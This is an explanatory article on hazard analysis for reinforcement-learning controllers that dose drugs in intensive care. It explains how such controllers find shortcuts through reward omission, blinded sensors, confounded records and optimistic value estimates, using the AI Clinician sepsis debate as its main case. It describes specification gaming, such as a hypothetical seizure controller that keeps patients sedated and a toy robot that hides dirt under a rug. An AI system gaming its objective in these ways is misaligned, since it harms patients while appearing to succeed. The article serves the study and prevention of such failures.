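# Hazard analysis for finding the shortcuts of learned clinical controllers before deployment

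## What a learned clinical controller optimises, and how shortcuts arise

A learned clinical controller is a computer program that repeatedly chooses or recommends treatment as a patient's condition changes, using a rule learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Researchers have built such programs to set drug doses in sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), adjust mechanical ventilators, manage sedation and control blood sugar, although most of this work remains far from routine care. Training adjusts the rule to score as well as possible on an objective, a number the designers specify as a measurable stand-in for the patient's good. A shortcut is a behaviour that scores well on the objective but doesn't help the patient, or even harms them. Hazard analysis is the engineering practice of working out how a system could injure someone before it goes into service. Engineers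 and clinicians have begun to apply it to learned controllers, hoping to find shortcuts before the controllers are used on patients.

### The loop and its score

The controller and the patient form a loop. Monitors, laboratory tests and nurses' entries supply measurements. The policy, the rule that maps the patient's recorded state to a treatment, turns those measurements into a dose or a setting. The treatment acts on the patient, so the next measurements reflect both the illness and the controller's earlier actions. Where the controller only advises, a clinician may accept, change, delay or ignore the recommendation. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that the clinician and the controller then jointly form the policy that treats the patient.

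Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains policies of this kind. At each time step $t$, the record describes the patient by a state $s_t$, the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, and the designers' formula assigns a reward $r_t$. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed extra oxygen. The state was one of 60, compressed from 243 features of the health record. The action, chosen once a day, was whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water. The reward was zero until the stay ended or reached eight days, and then +100 for a patient who left alive and −100 for one who died.

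The policy's score is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over patients whom the policy treats, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99. With one decision a day, a death on day eight keeps about 92% of its weight. With one decision an hour and the same $\gamma$, a complication a week later keeps about 18%. The choice of time step therefore strongly affects how much late harm counts, and anything the reward leaves out does not count at all.

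### Learning from old records

A program can learn to play a video game by trying moves and seeing what happens. Nobody can let a half-trained program experiment on patients in this way with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), so, as Zhao puts it, most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must learn a policy from a fixed set of records of past treatment, without trying anything on a patient.

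The same restriction applies to testing. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of patients whom clinicians treated according to their own. One common method, importance sampling, gives each old history a weight

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, an estimate of how the clinicians chose. A history in which the doctors did what the new policy would have done counts heavily. If at any point they did something that the new policy would never do, the weight is zero. The weighted average of the returns then serves as the estimate of $J(\pi)$.

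The method's weakness comes from taking a product over successive decisions. Suppose a policy with one firm recommendation per state agrees with the doctors four times in five. If agreement at each step is independent, only about 1% of histories match the policy throughout twenty decisions. The number of histories that in effect determine the estimate is called the effective sample size, and it can be very small. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports a sepsis policy for which 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of only a few dozen. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, the effective sample size was 3 of 2,531 patients in the training cohort and 8 of 274 in an outside cohort. The paper concedes that this is too few to judge the policy with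 reasonable certainty.

The estimate is therefore most dependable for policies that stay close to existing practice. Lee and colleagues designed their method to produce such a policy. Their final policy deferred to clinicians in 36 of the 60 states, recommended the majority choice in 22 and departed from it in 2. They estimated a fall in mortality from 3.8% to 2.2% among patients who passed through those two states, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. A shortcut is likely to be something that doctors seldom do, and off-policy evaluation is weakest for such actions.

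Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, reviewed 36 intensive-care papers that had appeared by March 2022. All 36 reported, using retrospective data, that the learned policy outperformed clinicians. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in every paper, mainly because of the evaluation procedure. Because the papers share this weakness, their results do not amount to 36 independent confirmations. Zhao's survey of September 2026 still describes a literature with many policies but little evidence from actual use.

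### A hypothetical seizure controller

An imaginary controller in an intensive care unit adjusts two infusions, an antiseizure drug and a sedative. Its only sensor is a detector, a program that reads the EEG (electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from scalp electrodes) and reports how many minutes of the past hour contained seizures. The reward is minus that number. In this example, which uses invented figures, the detector reports 20 seizure-minutes per hour in the untreated patient, 4 on a good dose of the antiseizure drug, and 0 under deep sedation.

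| Treatment | Reported seizure-minutes per hour | Reward per hour | Discounted return over 48 hours ($\gamma$ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −20 | −765 |
| Antiseizure drug | 4 | −4 | −153 |
| Deep sedation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seizure-minutes cannot fall below zero, so no policy can beat a return of zero, and deep sedation reaches it. This is not a training failure, since a better algorithm would find the sedative where a crude one might stop at the antiseizure drug. The objective also gives no reason to wake the patient. If lighter sedation allows even one seizure-minute, the return drops, so the optimum is to sedate for as long as the controller runs.

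The reward omits all the harms of that optimum. *Anesthetics in status epilepticus* (Fisch, De Stefano and colleagues, 2026) reviews observational studies that link prolonged sedation to infections, low blood pressure, depressed heart function and paralysis of the gut. Longer anaesthesia was also associated with more seizures on withdrawal, so this reward would favour never withdrawing the anaesthetic.

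A ban on deep sedation would remove the shortcut, but it would also remove a treatment that some patients need, such as those with refractory status epilepticus. Status epilepticus is a seizure, or a run of seizures without recovery of consciousness between them, that lasts five minutes or more. It is refractory when it persists after a benzodiazepine and a suitable second drug, which happens in 20–30% of cases according to Fisch and colleagues. *Refractory Status Epilepticus and Therapeutic Uncertainties* reports mortality of about 15% for cases that respond to treatment, 25% for refractory cases and 40% for those that continue or return despite 24 hours of anaesthesia. International guidelines recommend treating refractory cases with a deep coma for 24 to 48 hours, usually induced with propofol, midazolam or a barbiturate. The recommended duration rests mostly on expert consensus, and no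 randomised trial has settled it, but delaying anaesthesia once the condition is refractory has been associated with worse outcomes.

The right treatment depends on facts that the reward does not contain. Suppose the designers add a penalty of $c$ points for each hour of deep sedation. For the patient whom the drug brings down to 4 seizure-minutes, the controller selects the drug if $c$ is above 4. For a patient in refractory convulsive status whom the drug leaves at 18, it still selects the coma if $c$ is below 18. A penalty of 10 seems to suit both. A third patient would also have 18 seizure-minutes on the drug, but the seizures are non-convulsive and the patient is not comatose. Fisch and colleagues find little support for anaesthetic coma in such a patient. *Therapeutic coma in non-convulsive status epilepticus is associated with increased complications*, a retrospective cohort study,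 reports more deaths and more complications with coma in non-convulsive status, although doctors may have reserved it for sicker patients. With a penalty of 10, the controller still selects the coma for the third patient, because the detector reports the same 18 seizure-minutes.

### Four sources of shortcuts

A learned clinical controller can score highly without benefiting patients when its objective omits something that matters, when a treatment stops the sensor from detecting the patient's condition, when the records are misleading, or when maximisation favours options whose estimated scores are too high.

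Omission occurs when the sensor works and its reading is correct, but the reward leaves out a harm. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a reward for blood-pressure targets alone may produce a controller that gives too much vasopressor and causes long-term harm. Zhao adds that using length of stay as a reward can favour premature discharge. Fisch and colleagues cite a systematic review of seizure treatment covering 66 studies and 1,637 patients, in which barbiturates failed in 10% of cases, against 23% for midazolam and 42% for propofol. Barbiturates also caused low blood pressure in 82% of cases, against 44% and 40%. Mortality did not differ significantly once the reviewers took the cause of the seizures into account. An objective that counts only seizures would favour the barbiturate. Such a proxy can rank two treatments in the opposite order from the patient's interest. *Defining and Characterizing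 Reward Hacking* (2022) treats this kind of reversal formally.

When a sensor is blinded, the measurement itself is wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) contains the standard illustration, a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its eyes. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small working version. On a grid of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt, a simulated robot could carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it, and a simple sensor counted how many squares, excluding the bin's, looked clean. After 500 training episodes on the sensor's count alone, the robot scored 23 of a possible 24 but had delivered nothing to the bin. Osei also compared two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts. The one that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that used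 the bin averaged 23.9. This is a toy example, and Osei deliberately built in the gap between looking clean and being clean, but it shows that the score may not reveal which policy the robot is following.

Sedation could have the same effect on an EEG detector. As anaesthesia deepens, the trace passes from continuous activity to burst suppression, in which flat stretches alternate with bursts of high voltage, and finally to complete suppression. A detector that looks for the rhythm of a seizure would not find it in a flat trace. Fisch and colleagues also cite recordings from inside the skull in which burst suppression was confined to regions of the cortex even though it looked global on the scalp. A detector would therefore miss real seizures under such a trace, though this is an inference, as Fisch and colleagues did not examine automated detectors. A movement sensor would do worse, because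 in subtle status epilepticus the body is nearly still while the EEG shows a continuing seizure. In the seizure example, the zero in the bottom row of the table could therefore mean either that the sedative has stopped the seizures, while causing harm that the reward does not measure, or that it has hidden them.

Confounding can make records misleading. Doctors treat sicker patients differently, and sicker patients do worse, so an algorithm that lacks a full account of how sick they were may credit or blame the treatment. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of septic patients who receive fluids early because they are gravely ill and then die more often, which makes early fluids look dangerous. Seizure records have the same problem. *Effects of Epileptiform Activity on Discharge Outcome in Critically Ill Patients* (2022) notes that doctors reserve more aggressive treatment for more severely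 ill patients and that earlier studies were criticised for adjusting poorly for this. Records may also omit the reason for a treatment. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, doctors sometimes give anaesthetics to protect a comatose patient's airway rather than to stop a seizure, and the drug chart looks the same in both cases. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) raises the possibility that a policy will reproduce the withdrawal of treatment as if it were good practice when a family and its doctors have moved to comfort care and the record omits that decision.

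Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured how large such an effect can be, using data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The learned policies chose anti-clotting drugs, and the reward was based on disability three months later, which largely reflects how severe the stroke was on arrival. When the reward also penalised early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from facts known before treatment. Subtracting this prediction from the reward reduced the advantage to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). The subtraction may also have removed some genuine benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's conservative estimate, but that is much less than the three-quarters drop in the advantage. The study is a single-author preprint based on one country's registry, and it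 needs repeating elsewhere.

Leakage, which is closely related to confounding, occurs when the training data contain information that nobody had at the moment of decision. Suppose a neurologist writes a report on an overnight EEG the next morning, knowing how the night went, but the report is timestamped with the start of the recording. A policy that learns from the report will seem to predict the night's events when tested on past records, but it will lose that ability at the bedside, where the report has not yet been written. For this kind of reason, *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends that researchers separately record when an event occurred and when information about it became available.

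The last source is statistical, and would remain even with complete and honest records. Many algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$, by repeating the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

in which $s'$ is the state that follows and $a'$ ranges over the treatments available there. The maximum favours whichever estimate happens to err upwards. Suppose ten regimens all truly leave 4 seizure-minutes an hour, and the data give an estimate of each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 minute. The best-looking of the ten will on average appear to leave about 2.5. The update then passes that optimism back to the preceding step, where another maximum awaits it. Treatments that doctors rarely gave have the largest errors and so are over-represented among the winners, which fits Zhao's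 observation that a policy may recommend rare actions precisely where the data support them least. Across some 450 training runs, Rhee found that values read directly off the learned $Q$ were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, a method that fits a separate value function to one fixed policy. Fitted Q-evaluation has assumptions of its own, so the ratio measures disagreement between two estimates and not distance from the truth.

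### Which of these are specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and attributes it to the specification rather than to a flaw in the algorithm. In the paper's best-known example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

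In the strict sense, only omission and the blinded sensor fit that definition. They differ from the rest in what would happen if the policy were run on real patients and the reward added up exactly as written. The sedating controller would still score zero every night, and it would succeed in a large trial that measured only the detector's reports. A policy that owed its high estimated return to confounding or a lucky estimate would not achieve that return on real patients, so a trial would expose it even if it measured only the written objective. The remedies also differ, because a better reward cannot fix a policy whose advantage is an artefact of thin data, nor can more patients fix a reward that ignores the ventilator. When a published sepsis policy recommends a strange dose, the dose alone is not enough to tell which fault produced it.

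The distinction is not always clear. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment, so a simulated robot that exploits a bug in the simulator's physics counts as gaming. In that sense, a policy that exploits errors in a simulator built from hospital records would count too. Rhee's stroke reward is also hard to classify. Reducing disability at three months is a reasonable goal, and the error was to mistake a difference in prognosis for an effect of treatment, but Rhee himself relates the problem to a badly chosen proxy.

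### Why hazard analysis needs adapting

Hazard analysis was developed for engineered systems whose designers wrote the control logic. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the critical software in infusion pumps and pacemakers has had tightly defined functions, which make its behaviour predictable. An analyst can ask a pump's designer what the program does when the line blocks, and expect an answer. The designers of a learned policy choose the records, the reward and the training method, but optimisation produces the control logic. Habli and colleagues also argue that developers and clinicians only partly understand the intended function of such a system, and that no specification can fully represent it. An analyst can still inspect the commands the controller can issue, the sensors it depends on, and the reward, which is usually short.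 STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the outcomes that must not happen and works back to the commands that could lead to them. FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis) goes through the parts of a system and lists how each can fail. Objective red-teaming uses people or programs to search for ways the controller could score well while the patient does badly.

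## Shortcuts found in sepsis treatment policies

Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs no longer receive enough blood. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids, vasopressors or both, but they disagree about how much to give and when to start, and practice varies widely. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues proposed a learned policy for these decisions, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A group based mainly at Emory University published a critique within months, and the designers answered it in detail. The exchange is useful for studying shortcuts because the policy's objective, survival, was sensible, and most of the suspected faults lie elsewhere.

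### The design of the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues trained policies on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital and used the other 20% to choose among the policies. They tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States. The records covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour windows. For each window they extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and the treatments given, and a clustering algorithm sorted the windows into 750 patient states.

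Each action combined the total volume of fluid given in a window with the highest vasopressor dose in that window. The researchers divided each of these into five levels, one for none and four for increasing amounts, which gave 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end of the record and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. The external data did not include 90-day survival, so the test there used death in hospital.

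The researchers estimated transition probabilities by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. They then used an algorithm called policy iteration to find the action with the highest expected return in each state. They repeated this with 500 different clusterings of the data and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

To guard against strange advice, they also limited the policy to actions that doctors had taken fairly often and dropped transitions seen fewer than five times. They excluded patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the record after doctors had stopped their vasopressors, because the doctors were probably no longer trying to prolong life. This exclusion kept the policy from learning withdrawal of care as a treatment. It may also have introduced a bias, because it removed deaths that followed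 a stopped vasopressor but kept the patients who survived, which could make stopping look safer than it was.

In the external data, the AI Clinician's policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the treatments it selected had, on average, a reliably higher value than those of human clinicians, and that the system needed prospective testing before use.

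### An estimate close to the maximum

A value of 84.5 looks like a large but possible improvement on a scale that runs to 100. Discounting makes it much less plausible. The discount factor was 0.99 per window, and the paper's formula multiplies the final reward by $\gamma^{H-1}$ for a record of $H$ windows. A patient who survives with a full 72-hour record, or 18 windows, therefore contributes

$$100\times 0.99^{17}\approx 84.3$$

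and one who survives with a record of 14 windows contributes 87.8. An average of 84.5 is about what the formula would give if nearly every patient lived. The doctors' value fits the recorded outcomes much better. Hospital mortality in the external data was 16.4%, which corresponds to an average return of 67.2 before discounting and to between 57 and 59 after discounting over 14 to 18 windows.

No adjustment of fluids and vasopressors is likely to prevent almost all deaths from sepsis. More probably, a small number of histories, nearly all of survivors, determined the estimate. Komorowski and colleagues used a form of importance sampling in which the evaluated policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. If that 1% is split evenly, a single disagreement between doctor and policy reduces a history's weight by a factor of about 2,400,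 other things being equal. Few patients receive the treatment the policy recommends for 18 windows in a row, and those few dominate the average, as in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis example.

This is the statistical source of shortcuts. It operated when policy iteration chose the best action in each state, and again when the researchers chose the best of 500 policies by their estimated values. A lower confidence bound makes the second choice more cautious, and testing on other hospitals' patients removes the optimism that comes from choosing and testing on the same data, but neither step corrects an estimator that relies on a handful of histories. When Komorowski and colleagues varied the clustering used to model the doctors' behaviour, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the variants, so its advantage was not secure in the rest.

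### Withholding treatment from the sickest patients

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) start their critique from a baseline in the original paper. For each of the 500 models, Komorowski and colleagues had estimated the value of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone. In most of the models, this zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors. Nobody believes that septic patients would do better with no treatment, so Jeter and colleagues took the result as a sign of a fault in the model or its evaluation.

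They proposed a form of confounding as the mechanism. Doctors give the most drugs to the patients most likely to die, so the algorithm associates the drugs with death and learns to withhold them, a shortcut that comes from misleading records. Jeter and colleagues argue that the evaluation then hides the error, because the deaths of heavily treated patients count fully against the doctors but hardly at all against a policy that would have treated those patients differently.

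The designers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They point out that when importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy, it discards every patient who received any drug, so the estimate describes only the healthiest patients. They add that the AI Clinician cannot be a zero-drug policy in disguise, since it recommends vasopressors more often than the doctors gave them.

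The second argument is an answer to the charge that the policy is generally biased towards inaction, but it does not establish how the policy treats the very sick. A policy can give low doses to many mild cases and still withhold drugs from severe ones. The first argument explains the strange result, but accepting it means accepting that the estimator ranked a policy nobody would use above ordinary care. A high score from the same estimator is therefore weak evidence for any other policy.

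Jeter and colleagues overstate one part of their case when they describe importance sampling as part of the training and suggest that the policy could learn to "game the system" by acting differently from doctors in difficult cases. The original researchers ran policy iteration on the transition table and used importance sampling only to evaluate the finished policies and select one. The policy therefore could not learn to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, although selecting the best of 500 policies could still favour one that happened to benefit from them.

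In principle, importance sampling can account for difficult cases. If one very sick patient in ten received the treatment the policy recommends, that patient is counted ten times to represent the whole group. This works when there are enough such patients and they resemble those they represent. Over a long sequence of decisions, there may be no patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout, and any who did match may have been treated differently from the others because they were less ill than their records show. Komorowski and colleagues reply that little can be inferred either way where the two policies differ, and that nothing indicates a preference for the least sick. The first point is correct, but it means that the policy's advice remains untested in the cases where it matters most.

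### Rare treatments and lucky estimates

Even without confounding, an unusual treatment is most likely to look best by chance in the sickest patients. Suppose that 60% of patients in a hypothetical state die whatever treatment they receive. Several hundred patients had the usual treatment, so its estimated return is close to the true value of −20. Doctors also gave each of ten unusual treatments to five patients. For each of these treatments, there is a 9% chance that at least four of the five patients survive, which gives an estimated return of +60 or more. The chance that at least one of the ten gets such an estimate is about 60%, and an algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will then recommend an unusual one.

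Among patients with mild illness, another treatment has little room to look better by chance. If only 2% die on the usual treatment, its true return is +96, and the estimated return of another treatment cannot exceed +100. The danger is therefore greatest where the usual treatment has reliably poor results and any large deviation in a small group looks like evidence of a better treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues' reply offers evidence that their policy did not behave in this way. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. An even split among the 25 actions would give each 4%, so these recommendations were not unusual. The training data held about 260 decisions per state on average, and 5% of that is about 13 decisions. That is enough to show that doctors had used the treatment, but it is weak evidence of the treatment's effect on survival.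 In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the share was 5% or less. The precaution rules out treatments that nobody had tried, but the policy could still favor a treatment because the few patients who received it happened to do well.

The reply also defends the transition table with a simulation of 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47% against an actual 22.5%, and the average length was 14.51 windows against 14.42. This is some of the evidence of fit that Jeter and colleagues had asked for, but a table built by counting transitions will reproduce the averages of its source data almost automatically. The comparison therefore checks the calculation more than it checks the table's predictions of what would happen under different treatment, which the learned policy depends on.

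### Points that turn on one patient or one cohort

Jeter and colleagues tried to rebuild the AI Clinician before its code was public. They used 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and one-hour windows instead of four-hour ones. Their version also had a high estimated value, about 40, whereas they expected 15 to 20 based on the group's 40% mortality. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) stayed under the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period.

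Komorowski and colleagues reject this as evidence about their own model, with good reason. The rebuilt version used a different cohort, and one selected history is not enough to characterize a policy. They also observe that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests unrecorded circumstances. The example does show that a policy built by similar methods can have a high estimated value and still make a clinically disturbing recommendation. Clinicians can look for such cases by reviewing individual histories, and researchers can look for them by changing one input at a time. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a counterfactual audit of this kind, which found that a learned sepsis policy lowered the vasopressor dose as levels of lactate, a marker of poor circulation,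 rose.

The two groups also disagree about which patients belong in the data. Only about a third ever received a vasopressor, and Jeter and colleagues conclude that the rest did not need the AI Clinician, so it earned credit for recommending nothing. Komorowski and colleagues answer that this treats the doctors' decisions as the gold standard, and that knowing when not to start a drug is part of the task. That is a sound reason to include those patients. They also cite a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine, a vasopressor, improved control of shock, but this is a short-term result and the trial did not test the AI Clinician's rules.

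The reply largely resolves the concern about the quality of the external data. Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of eligible external patients appeared to have sepsis, which is implausibly high. Adding back the 901,383 patients who had received no antibiotics or had no sample taken for infection lowers the share to about 10.4%. The reply also acknowledges a weakness in the original comparison between dose and mortality. The analysis averaged the gap between given and recommended doses over a patient's whole record, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

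### Why survival alone was the reward

Jeter and colleagues would have added rewards for short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. They argue that with a single reward at the end, the algorithm cannot learn how vasopressors and fluids affect blood pressure and may recommend vasopressors for patients whose pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues respond that trials of different pressure targets found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improve pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes worsened survival. They chose to reward 90-day survival because it matters to patients.

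Each choice of reward guards against one source of shortcuts and increases exposure to another. A reward for blood pressure leaves out the harm done by the doses, so a controller can score well by raising the pressure with harmful ones. Survival was a defensible objective and leaves out less, although a patient who recovers fully gets the same score as one who leaves hospital disabled. But it provides only one outcome per patient for judging as many as 18 decisions, so the effect of each dose is hard to separate from chance and from the severity of the illness.

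### The effect of a drug appears before the decision

Jeter and colleagues object, among other things, to the four-hour windows. Vasopressors act almost at once, so within a single window a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a nurse can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that window may then show a normal pressure alongside a substantial dose, and a policy trained on it could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise between the available data and the need to model rapid changes, but they do not address the loss of the order of events within a window.

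*Off by a beat* (Tang et al., 2026) identifies this as a general error in how researchers prepare hospital records. The invented record below shows how it arises. At noon the patient's blood pressure is low. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 12:10, and by 12:30 the pressure has recovered.

| Window | Average mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 08:00–12:00 | 58 | 0 |
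| 2: 12:00–16:00 | 72 | 0.2 |

The tempting way to prepare this record is to read across each row. The first row then becomes the training example "pressure 58, no vasopressor", and the second becomes "pressure 72, dose 0.2". In the second example the dose produced the pressure of 72, so the state already contains the effect of the action. The correct pairing takes the state from the end of one window and the action from the next:

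$$(s,a)=(58,\;0.2)$$

because 58 was what the doctor knew when deciding on the dose.

The error can reverse the policy's advice. Suppose that patients with this history usually survive. The policy learns that a dose of 0.2 is a good choice at a pressure of 72, but its training data never pair that dose with the pressure of 58 that prompted it. At the bedside, the policy receives measurements from the window that has just ended, so it may recommend no vasopressor while the pressure is 58 and then recommend starting one after the pressure has recovered for some other reason.

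According to secondary accounts of Tang and colleagues' paper, over 80% of studies have this fault, and 44.7% of patient states received inappropriate advice as a result. Some states occur far more often than others, so the share of patients affected may differ from 44.7%. If the 80% figure is even roughly right, the fault affects most of the literature, not just the AI Clinician.

This shortcut comes from leakage, a type of misleading record. Shorter windows reduce leakage but do not remove it while state and action share a window, because a vasopressor can change blood pressure within minutes. Shifting the action by one window directly corrects the order of state and action and requires no extra data. Long windows still cause delays, since a policy that makes a decision every four hours cannot respond to a collapse that begins just after one decision until the next.

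Komorowski and colleagues had checked for a related fault. Hospital databases often record a laboratory result under the time the blood was drawn, before anyone has seen the result. They shifted the results of the slower tests four hours later in the external data, and the estimated value barely changed, at 85.1. The check left out vital signs, which respond fastest to vasopressors. It was also insensitive, because a survivor with a 17-window record contributes 85.1, and an estimate already near its maximum has little room to change.

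Evaluation on old records is poorly suited to finding a timing error if the same procedure prepared the training and test data, because the test patients' states then also contain the effects of treatment and the policy keeps its unfair advantage. A prospective trial would remove that advantage. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 45 had relied solely on retrospective evaluation, two had used a simulated environment, and three had used a prospective trial in people. Researchers retrained the AI Clinician after a hazard analysis drew attention to sudden changes in vasopressor dose, a different fault from the indexing error.

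### Severity hidden in the reward

Even when records are correctly timed, a policy can be rewarded for the kind of patient it treats. Survival after sepsis depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start, as does recovery from stroke, the condition in which Rhee measured this effect. The large drop in apparent benefit described earlier came from a reward that also penalised early deterioration. Rhee found a smaller drop with the simpler reward that he regards as typical of the field. The learned policy's advantage over physicians fell from 0.0069 (p = 0.048) to 0.0033 (p = 0.132) after he subtracted each patient's predicted outcome from the reward.

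In an ideal evaluation, subtracting the predicted outcome would not change the gap between the learned policy's score and the physicians' score. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so subtracting it shifts both scores by the same amount. A change in the gap therefore points to an error in at least one estimate. The policy's original score probably included differences in prognosis that the evaluation method failed to separate from the effects of the drugs.

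Prognosis may not explain the whole change in this comparison, because the simple reward included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and the adjusted reward dropped both. Rhee's analysis of 35,744 patients with one-year outcomes is cleaner, because the two rewards differed only in whether he subtracted the average outcome or each patient's predicted outcome. The apparent advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Even the larger figure is only 0.08 of a point on the 0-to-6 disability scale.

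The E-value, a common check for confounding, had not revealed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For the reward with the deterioration penalty it was 18.37, which would ordinarily suggest a robust finding. But the severity was in the record, so a test for unrecorded factors did not address the problem. Rhee's direct analysis of recurrent stroke, which the drugs are meant to prevent, found no significant reduction (p = 0.12 to 0.23).

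The stroke policy's apparent gain is an example of misleading records, but the finding does not automatically apply to sepsis. Rhee modelled two decisions per patient, at the acute stage and at discharge, and 98.3% of the recorded state did not change between them, whereas septic patients can change within minutes. The same check would still be easy to apply to sepsis policies. A researcher could predict each patient's chance of survival from measurements taken before the first decision, subtract it from the ±100 reward, and see how much of a policy's advantage remained.

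Rhee also applied a six-step checklist to three highly cited papers, including the original AI Clinician study, and found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation, his preferred way of estimating a policy's value. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the AI Clinician's value with importance sampling, which has different weaknesses from reading values directly from a learned $Q$. The omission therefore does not mean that the AI Clinician's value was inflated by the large factors Rhee measured for values read that way.

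### A favourable result for vasopressin

The OVISS study (2025) used past records to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add for some patients already receiving norepinephrine. This is a narrower problem than the one the AI Clinician addressed. In external data, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower mortality. This result is more encouraging than a high estimated return alone, because it compares recorded deaths and the association held outside the data used to learn the rule.

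External data can show that a rule is not a quirk of one hospital's records, but they are less able to rule out a habit that many hospitals share. Suppose doctors generally add vasopressin late, when a patient is not responding to norepinephrine. Late starters will then have higher mortality than early starters in every database, even if the timing of the drug makes no difference, and a rule to start early will seem to save lives everywhere. Adjusting for recorded severity reduces this bias as far as the record captures what worried the doctor. The comparison is also complicated because a patient must survive long enough to receive a drug that the rule recommends for later. Careful alignment of the comparison can deal with that problem, but only randomisation would balance the unrecorded reasons for starting early or late.

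*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read studies of this kind, reports that the OVISS reward function assigned −20 to death and +1 to a decrease in the norepinephrine dose, with a discount factor of 0.99. It warns that small repeated rewards can add up and disproportionately influence the policy. On these two terms alone, and ignoring discounting, a policy that obtained one more decrease per patient but raised mortality by five percentage points would earn the same average reward as a policy that did neither.

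Vasopressin could earn those points without helping the patient. It raises blood pressure itself, so doctors can often reduce norepinephrine after starting it. The reward then records an improvement, even though the patient may need as much total support as before. If the learned rule does exploit this, the source is omission, because the reward counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. No published result shows that the OVISS rule depends on this effect, and the rule's association with lower mortality is some evidence against a serious conflict between the two terms.

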